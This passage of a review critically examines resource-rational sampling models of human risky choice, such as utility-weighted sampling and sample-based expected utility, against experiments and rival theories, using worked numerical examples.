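Without noise, however, the model can explain the result only for some numbers of samples, and the derivation gives no reason to choose those numbers. With seven samples, for example, six wins outweigh one zero, and the model takes the risky gain 70% of the time and the risky loss 28%. Noise would make the predictions less sensitive to the exact number of samples, and it would make the model sample the zeros more often.

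### Learning the payoffs before or after the odds

The learning rule in utility-weighted sampling strengthens a memory when the outcome occurs, so the person has to know the outcome's value at that moment. *How to Change the Weight of Rare Events in Decisions from Experience* (Hotaling, Jarvstad and colleagues, 2019) varied when people learned the values, though not as a test of this rule.

In four experiments with 489 participants, a robot arm drew red and blue balls from two boxes. Red balls were worth nothing, and blue balls were worth an amount that differed between boxes. Some participants saw the amount on each blue ball as the robot drew it. The others knew only that blue balls were worth something, and learned the amount when they had to choose. Everyone saw a complete set of draws that matched the true odds.

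Participants who saw the values after the draws took more risks on average than those who saw them during the draws, mainly when the riskier box had a small chance of paying. Hotaling and colleagues measured probability weighting with a parameter that equals 1 when people use the true odds and falls below 1 when they overweight small chances. It was 1.02 for those who saw the values during the draws and 0.69 for those who saw them afterwards. By their formula, a 10% chance counted as about 10% for the first group and 17% for the second.

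If utility strengthens memories as they form, a rare ball marked $16 should leave a stronger memory than a blue ball of unknown value. The rare reward should then have counted for more, not less, among people who saw the values early. Surprise alone can't explain the difference either, because a rare blue ball was equally unusual in both groups.

Defenders of the theory could answer that once the values appear on the screen, the choice resembles one with stated odds, and the larger payoff attracts attention. That would explain the overweighting in the late group. But the early group should also have overweighted the rare reward, unless its members recalled enough outcomes for the importance weights to remove most of the bias.

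A further manipulation gives the theory some support. In two of the experiments, the ball flashed and a tone sounded for some participants whenever the robot drew the riskier box's rare outcome. When that outcome was a reward and people could see its value, the flash and tone lowered the weighting parameter from 1.06 to 0.75, meaning that people overweighted small chances. They had no reliable effect on people who did not yet know the values, and highlighting a rare zero did not change choices. Attention during learning can therefore increase a rare reward's influence, and knowing the reward's value seems to matter, although knowing it did not produce overweighting without the flash and tone.

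*MEM-EX* (Hotaling, Donkin and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on memory errors. In this model, people store each draw separately but sometimes attach the wrong value to it. Suppose one ball in ten pays and people misremember each draw with probability 0.1. They remember the real reward 90% of the time and misremember an average of 0.9 of the nine zeros as rewards, so on average they recall 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 rewards in ten draws instead of one.

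Such errors make any rare outcome seem more common, whether or not it is extreme. An error rate just under 9% would turn a 10% chance into the 17% estimated for the late group. Hotaling and colleagues suggest that learning the values late causes more errors because people have to update memories they have already formed. In the model, people can also base a choice on a few randomly recalled outcomes and recall salient outcomes more readily, so the model can include a bias like the one in utility-weighted sampling without making that bias the main explanation.

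### How utility-weighted sampling explains the gap

Lieder and colleagues offer two explanations for the description–experience gap. The first is that people who learn from experience may miss a rare event or gradually forget it. Someone who opens a door a few times, sees no prize and then avoids the door has no memory of a prize.

The second explanation is that different outcomes count as extreme in the two kinds of choice, because the model for stated odds compares the options with each other, while the learning model compares each outcome with a reference value.

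Consider a choice between a sure loss of 10 and an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 22. Compared with the sure loss, the gamble turns out either 12 better or 12 worse. When the odds are stated, both possibilities come to mind equally often, so people are equally likely to choose either option. If people learn from experience and use zero as the reference value, they recall the loss of 22 eleven times as often as the gain of 2, and someone who recalled a single outcome would take the gamble only 8% of the time. Lieder and colleagues report that people in the Technion competition also took more risks in problems of this kind when they read the odds than when they learned from experience.

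Lieder and colleagues tested the whole account on the 60 Technion test problems. For each problem, they subtracted the learning model's prediction from that of the model for stated odds, then compared the result with the same difference in people's choices. The models predicted the direction of the difference correctly in 95% of the problems, and predicted and observed differences correlated at 0.89, but the typical error was still 19 percentage points.

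The test does not show how much of this success comes from utility weighting. Lieder and colleagues fitted each model to the kind of choices it was meant to predict, and any two models that predicted both kinds well would also predict the difference between the two kinds. A learning model without a bias towards extreme outcomes would also miss rare events that never occurred. Forgetting cannot have contributed to the predictions, because the forgetting rate fitted to the Technion choices was zero.

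The students in Mason and colleagues' experiment turned down a 10% chance of 40 points three-quarters of the time, even though they had seen that prize repeatedly. Missed events cannot explain this result either, so the students must have neglected the prize because of how they remembered or weighed it.

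## Judging whether a good fit shows rational use of limited computation

Utility-weighted sampling reproduces many of people's choices when the number of samples and the amount of noise are set suitably. To show that these choices are a rational use of limited computation, a modeller also needs evidence that people have the limits the model assumes, and that drawing only a few samples is the best they can do under those limits.

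### Whether the fitted limits are stable

Lieder and colleagues fitted the basic and learning versions of their model three times each. The noise in the table is a standard deviation, expressed as a fraction of the payoff range.

| Data | Version | Samples | Noise | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technion problems, stated odds | Basic | 10 | 0.17 | 7% |
| Door experiments with memory tests | Basic | 4 | 0.05 | not in the model |
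| First four door experiments | Basic | 2 | 0.65 | not in the model |
| First four door experiments | Learning | 1 | 0.10 | 64% |
| Door experiments with memory tests | Learning | 2 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Technion problems, learned odds | Learning | 9 | 0.10 | 12% |

People should think longer when more is at stake, so a changing number of samples is not an objection in itself. But the Technion problems needed the most samples, even though Lieder and colleagues describe them as low-stakes decisions.

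The changes in noise are harder to defend. Lieder and colleagues attribute the noise to the brain's limited range of firing rates, but fitting the basic model requires 13 times as much noise for one group of door experiments as for the other, even though the same experimenters ran both groups and several doors paid the same amounts in both. A change in one parameter can also compensate for a change in another. In the first four door experiments, the noise falls from 0.65 in the basic model to 0.10 in the learning version, which also allows random choices, and these account for 64% of all choices.

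For choices with stated odds, Lieder and colleagues applied a stricter test by reusing the values fitted to the Technion data for the other effects. The model then predicted an Allais effect much smaller than the one observed, as we might expect if the fitted values describe one data set rather than a fixed capacity.

### What a sample costs

Lieder and colleagues concede that imagining an outcome may take so little time or effort that rational people would draw many more samples and show much smaller biases. Without an independent measure of that time or effort, they conclude only that the biases "could be resource-rational in principle".

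The rational number of samples depends heavily on what each one costs, as the earlier choice between a sure dollar and a ticket with a 10% chance of $99 shows. The ticket is worth $8 more on average. Under the noise-free counting rule, going from one sample to three raises the chance of choosing the ticket from 84.5% to 93.5%, which adds 72 cents, or 36 cents per extra sample. Going from three to five adds 14 cents per extra sample. Stopping after one sample is therefore rational only if a sample costs more than 36 cents.

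Suppose instead that a sample takes 0.3 seconds and the person values their time at $15 an hour. Each sample then costs an eighth of a cent, and the best number of samples is 17, which takes about five seconds. With 17 samples, the person would take the ticket more than 99.9% of the time. If all the payoffs were in cents instead of dollars, the best number would be five. Researchers who measured the cost of a sample could therefore predict the number of samples, and how it should change with the stakes, before looking at anyone's choices.

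Lieder and colleagues suggest several ways to measure how long a sample takes. Experimenters could time a single sample using methods from perception research, or limit the time for a choice and record how much people's choices vary. Models of spiking neurons could give a lower limit on the time per sample. That would limit how many samples people could draw in a given time, and therefore how much a bonus for accuracy could reduce the biases.

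Applying the counting rule to stated gambles takes more computation than drawing samples. A person also has to read the probabilities and judge the difference in payoff for each pair of outcomes, and two gambles with ten outcomes each have 100 pairs. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that this computation becomes prohibitive, and they limit their model of stated odds to gambles with few outcomes. But those are also the gambles whose expected value a person could most easily calculate instead.

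### Time pressure, mental load and higher stakes

If people draw fewer samples when they are hurried or distracted, their choices should change in predictable ways. Lieder and colleagues expect time pressure and mental load to make people's attitudes to risk differ more between gains and losses. They also expect extreme events to influence choices less when people are told or paid to think through more outcomes. But their model also implies that more thought makes some biases worse, as in choices between a gamble and its expected value. So a result in either direction could fit the theory unless researchers calculate the prediction for their particular gambles in advance.

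The evidence about stakes is indirect. Lieder and colleagues report that their model needs more samples to fit the choices of contestants on the game show *Deal or No Deal*, who play for large sums, than those of participants in the Technion contest. But the two groups differed in many ways besides the stakes, and the model has no rule for setting the number of samples. The 2019 experiment on deliberation supports sample-based expected utility only if people stopped after an even number of samples.

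Experiments with the Ultimatum Game manipulate time more clearly. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people usually reject offers below about 30% of the sum.

In *A Resource-Rational Process Model of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game*, Nobandegani, Destais and Shultz (2020) assume that responders compare an offer with the offers they expected. Responders sample from those expectations and accept if the estimated difference in utility is positive. The paper applies this model to a 2003 experiment by Sutter and colleagues, in which responders had either 10 or 100 seconds to decide about a share of €10. Responders with 10 seconds accepted every offer above 45% of the total,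 and those with 100 seconds accepted every offer above 15%. The model's thresholds are 45% with one sample and 22% with 100 samples.

The model gets the direction of the change right, but Nobandegani and colleagues raised the number of samples a hundredfold to represent ten times as much time. The model also predicts that more time should make people reject the lowest offers more often, which these thresholds cannot test. A responder who draws one sample may happen to imagine an even lower offer and so accept a poor one, whereas a responder who draws many reliably accepts offers that are better than expected and rejects those that are worse. An account in which thought makes people more selfish predicts the opposite effect of time. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to compare how often hurried and unhurried people accept offers well below what they expect.

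Experiments on mental load raise the same problem. In 2011, De Neys and colleagues found that responders generally rejected more offers while holding something else in memory. If load reduces the number of samples, the model predicts that responders will reject more offers above the expected amount but fewer below it.

For most of the other effects, nobody had run such a test when the modellers published their explanations. In *A Resource-Rational Process Model of Violation of Cumulative Independence*, Cao, Nobandegani and Shultz (2022) write that direct evidence for their explanation would require experiments with time pressure or mental load.

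### Objections to the general method

Lieder and Griffiths presented their five-step method in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2020. In a commentary published with it, *The importance of constraints on constraints*, Bates, Sims and Jacobs objected that the method does not restrict what may count as a constraint. Models of different mental abilities can then rest on unrelated limits. Modellers are also free to choose the goal. Lieder and colleagues minimise the mean squared error of an estimate, although in Russian roulette the estimation method with the largest error leads to the best decisions.

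In another commentary, *Can resources save rationality?*, Mandelbaum, Won and colleagues pointed to cases in which people revise their beliefs in the wrong direction, such as becoming more confident in a belief after seeing evidence against it. Limited computation can explain why someone responds too weakly to evidence, but it does not obviously explain why they would revise a belief in the opposite direction.

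Lieder and Griffiths replied that resource-rational analysis is an advance in method, a way to find out which processes the mind uses and why. This is a reasonable defence, since a modeller can learn from a failed prediction. But if researchers may keep revising the assumed limits until the model fits, the final fit is not evidence that people are rational unless the same limits go on to predict something new.

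Another objection is that people waste resources that a little more thought would clearly save. *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of Violation of Stochastic Dominance* (Xia, Nobandegani and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the health plans that 23,894 employees of an American firm chose. Most chose a dominated plan, meaning that another available plan was at least as good whatever happened and sometimes better. They overspent by the equivalent of 24% of their premiums. For someone paying $2,000 a year in premiums, that is $480, likely far more than the value of an hour spent comparing plans.

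A defender could answer that employees do not know in advance that a comparison will save them $480. Lieder and colleagues make a similar point about laboratory gambles, arguing that a strategy is rational if it works well across the decisions people normally face. This standard is fair, but applying it requires data on how often such comparisons save money and how long they take, because without those data almost any mistake could be defended as rational.

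### Rivals that predict similar choices

A successful prediction does not favour utility-weighted sampling if other theories make the same prediction. The closest rival is salience theory, which the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed in 2012. In their theory, people pay more attention to pairs of payoffs that differ greatly, so a large prize or loss gets too much weight. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but point out that, unlike salience theory, their theory derives the bias rather than just describing it, and covers memory as well as choices between stated gambles.

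Adding the same amount to every payoff would help to distinguish salience theory from utility-weighted sampling. In salience theory, the difference between $1 and $100 stands out more than the difference between $1,001 and $1,100. In utility-weighted sampling with stated odds, the two differences count equally, because the addition changes neither the difference nor the range of payoffs. If people's choices shifted after the addition, that would favour salience theory.

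Decision by sampling, which Stewart, Chater and Brown introduced in 2006, also assumes that people draw on a few remembered examples, but that they use them to judge how large an amount is. The value of $4 is its rank among the amounts that come to mind. It seems large if those are $1, $2, $3 and $8, because it is larger than three of the four, but small if they are $3, $6, $7 and $8, because it is larger than only one. Someone who has recently seen many small amounts should therefore value a moderate prize more.

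*A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* (Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin, 2025) tested this prediction online. Some earlier experiments had changed the range of amounts along with their ranks, and others had tested the groups on different gambles. In the new experiment, participants first made choices involving mostly low or mostly high amounts. Everyone then faced the same test choices, such as a 60% chance of $4.00 or a 77% chance of $3.20. The analysis of 728 people found strong evidence that the earlier amounts did not affect which options people chose or how strongly they preferred them. Forsgren and colleagues conclude that the model is false for this kind of choice, though they encourage other laboratories to repeat the test.

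When the odds are stated, utility-weighted sampling predicts that earlier amounts affect choices only if they change the range, so it does better on this test than decision by sampling. But so does any theory in which recent amounts have no influence. Neither model can explain why people chose differently when the same payoffs and probabilities described jobs on a website instead of gambles, because neither distinguishes a job from a gamble.

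A different kind of rival explanation attributes the bias to how people perceive probabilities. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the brain encodes each probability as a noisy signal, then makes the best estimate it can from that signal and past experience. People typically treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Under this theory, that pattern can occur only if the signal is most precise near 0 and 1.

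To see why, suppose the signal is the log-odds of the probability, log(p/(1 − p)), plus noise with a standard deviation σ. Probabilities near 0 and 1 are then easiest to tell apart. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand and the noise is small, the average error away from the two ends is about

2σ² · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

With σ = 0.5, a 10% chance seems like 13.6% on average, and a 90% chance like 86.4%. No payoff appears in the formula.

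Tong and colleagues found the distortion in data from 86 people who judged what percentage of the dots in a display were a certain colour. No money depended on a dot's colour, so weighting by utility cannot explain these errors. In another experiment, the researchers changed which percentages appeared most often. People's expectations shifted to match, but the estimated precision remained highest near 0% and 100%.

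Changing a payoff while keeping its probability fixed would distinguish this account from utility-weighted sampling. If the distortion arises from how people perceive probabilities, it should be the same for a 10% chance of $5 and a 10% chance of $500. This account also cannot explain why people favour the more extreme outcome when a door leads to one of two equally likely outcomes. Both biases may still exist, as Lieder and colleagues themselves suggest.

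When people learn the odds by observing outcomes, the way they search may be enough to make rare events seem over- or underweighted. Hof, Zilker and Pachur (2025), in *How sampling strategies shape experience-based risky choice*, simulated people who differ in how often they switch between two options and in how they compare them. Some compare each option's total, and others choose the option that wins more rounds.

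Suppose people choose between a 10% chance of 32 and a sure 3 after seeing five draws from each option. A person who compares totals takes the gamble if they see the prize at least once, which happens 41% of the time. A person who compares one draw from each option per round takes it only if the prize appears in at least three of the five rounds, which happens less than 1% of the time. Someone who saw only the final choices would say that the second person underweights the rare prize, although both people may have seen the same outcomes. Hof and colleagues found that frequent switching between options strengthens this apparent underweighting when people compare round by round.

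Experimenters could test this explanation by showing everyone the same outcomes but varying how often the display switches between options. Utility-weighted sampling predicts that switching has no effect. Its learning version predicts an effect of expectations that does not follow from any of these rivals. Someone who expected a large reward should later give a neutral outcome too much weight, and someone who expected nothing should give it too little.

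### How far sample-based expected utility extends

Nobandegani and various colleagues have applied sample-based expected utility to a much wider range of behaviour than Lieder and colleagues considered. They present this breadth as a step towards a unified account of human decision-making. They use the same formula for the sampling distribution throughout, but vary the other settings. In the table, the exponents are the powers to which the model raises gains and the size of losses.

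| Behaviour | Samples | Exponents | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 0.85 and 0.95 | The other player cooperates half the time |
| St. Petersburg paradox | 1 | 0.35 and 0.45 | None |
| Ultimatum Game | 1, or 100 with more time | 0.85 and 0.95 | Expected offers follow a bell curve |
| Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes | 2 | 0.85 and 0.95 | Losses count double |
| Dominance violations | 1 to 10, equally common | 0.85 and 0.95 | Half of people simplify the gambles first |
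| Violations of cumulative independence | 1 to 6, equally common | 0.85 and 0.95 | Everyone cancels shared outcomes, and the curve applies to differences in money |

Doubling the weight on losses does not affect the Allais choices, which involve no losses, but it does affect the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer a known chance of winning to an unknown one. Nobandegani and colleagues split each possible version of the unknown gamble into a sure amount and a fair bet. With losses doubled, the fair bet has a negative expected utility, which counts against the unknown option. They do not split the known option, so the extra weight on losses can itself produce the preference.

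In the St. Petersburg paradox, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 for heads on the first toss and doubles with each further toss. The expected payoff is infinite, because each possible length of the game adds 50 cents, yet people offer only a few dollars to play. Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues (2019) reproduce these low bids with a single sample in *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of the St. Petersburg Paradox*.

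The model also uses an exponent of 0.35 for gains instead of the usual 0.85, which makes large prizes worth much less. The lower exponent is necessary because, with one sample, the average estimate is approximately Σ p·u² divided by Σ p·u, which for this gamble is finite only if the exponent is below 0.5. But with an exponent of 0.35, ordinary expected utility without sampling already values the gamble at about $2.50, so the utility curve can explain the low bids without any limit on computation.

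The model's bids are also seriously flawed. Nobandegani and colleagues vary the smallest prize from $1 to $10 and report that the average bid rises almost in a straight line, as people's bids do. But their plotted bids rise only to about $4.50, so the simulated people would refuse to pay $5 for a gamble that always pays at least $10. This seems to happen because the model treats units of utility as dollars. Calculating the average estimate in units of utility gives about 1.8 when the smallest prize is $1 and 4.2 when it is $10, which matches the plot. The correlation of 0.98 between the average bid and the smallest prize does not reveal this problem.

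For dominance violations, the extra assumption about simplifying gambles is important. One of the pairs that Xia and colleagues simulate is:

- a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12
- an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12

The first gamble dominates the second because it has at least as high a chance of paying any given amount or more. It therefore has the higher expected utility for any utility curve that rises with money, and the noise-free counting rule can't choose the second more than half the time. But in three of Birnbaum's tests with more complicated gambles, 63% to 67% of people chose the dominated one.

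Xia and colleagues assume that half of people first remove the smallest outcome from each gamble. If the remaining probabilities are then scaled up to total 100%, the first gamble seems worth $91.68 and the second $95.67, so removing the $12 outcome is enough to reverse the preference. Xia and colleagues describe such editing as broadly consistent with rational use of limited resources, but leave it to future work to show that it is the best way to simplify a gamble. Until that is shown, the model explains part of the error by assuming that people make another error, ignoring the smallest outcome.

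### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The most impressive extension is to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 75 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 85 and the cooperator gets 25. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, yet many people cooperate even when they play only once. Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games*, argue that selfish players with limited computation would also cooperate.

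Their model works as follows.

1. The player assumes that the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating is then a gamble between 75 and 25, and defecting a gamble between 85 and 30.
2. The model draws one outcome from each gamble independently. This gives four equally likely pairs, in which cooperating is 10 worse (75 against 85), 45 better (75 against 30), 60 worse (25 against 85) or 5 worse (25 against 30).
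3. Pairs come to mind roughly in proportion to the size of the difference, so the pair that favours cooperating comes to mind 45/120 = 37.5% of the time.
4. A player who draws one sample cooperates whenever that pair comes to mind.

With its utility curve and exact sampling formula, the model gives a cooperation rate of 37.2%. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment with this game, people who did not know the other player's move cooperated 37% of the time. Nobandegani and colleagues did not fit any parameter to this result. They assumed one sample and even odds, and took the utility curve from earlier work.

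The correlation of 0.9998 that Nobandegani and colleagues report is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the model with the cooperation index rather than with people's choices. The index is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection divided by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, which here is (75 − 30)/(85 − 25) = 0.75. Earlier experiments had found that cooperation rises linearly with this index. If utility equals points and pairs come to mind in proportion to their differences, the model's cooperation rate is always half the index, because the four differences add up to twice the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. Under those assumptions, the correlation follows from the algebra.

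They also compare the model directly with people in 11 games that differ in the payoff for mutual defection, and report a correlation of 0.99. But the human cooperation rates in their plot range from about 20% to 70%, and the model's from near zero to about 30%. A correlation doesn't measure such differences in level. With one sample, the model can never predict a cooperation rate above 50%, because the pair that counts most against cooperating always has a larger difference than the pair that favours it.

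Shafir and Tversky also told some participants what the other player had done. People cooperated 3% of the time with a known defector and 16% of the time with a known cooperator. The model correctly predicts less cooperation in both cases than when the move is unknown. However, if the player is 99% sure of the other's move, the calculated rates are 6% with a likely defector and 4% with a likely cooperator, the reverse of the observed order. If the player is certain, both calculated rates are zero.

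The main difficulty is that the second step draws an outcome for each option independently. In the pair of draws that favours cooperating, the first player compares both players cooperating with both defecting. But the other player makes only one move, and it does not depend on what the first player chooses. If the first player imagined a single move by the other and compared both options against it, defecting would always be better, by 10 points or by 5. The first player would then never cooperate, however few samples they drew.

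Lieder and colleagues find it especially plausible that people compare outcomes in pairs when both outcomes share a cause, such as the weather in their shirt and jacket example. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shared cause is the other player's move. Drawing few samples does affect the result, since a player who drew many would defect even with independent draws. But cooperation also requires the player to misrepresent the game, and Nobandegani and colleagues do not show that this mistake saves any effort. A player can see that defecting pays more just by comparing 85 with 75 and 30 with 25.
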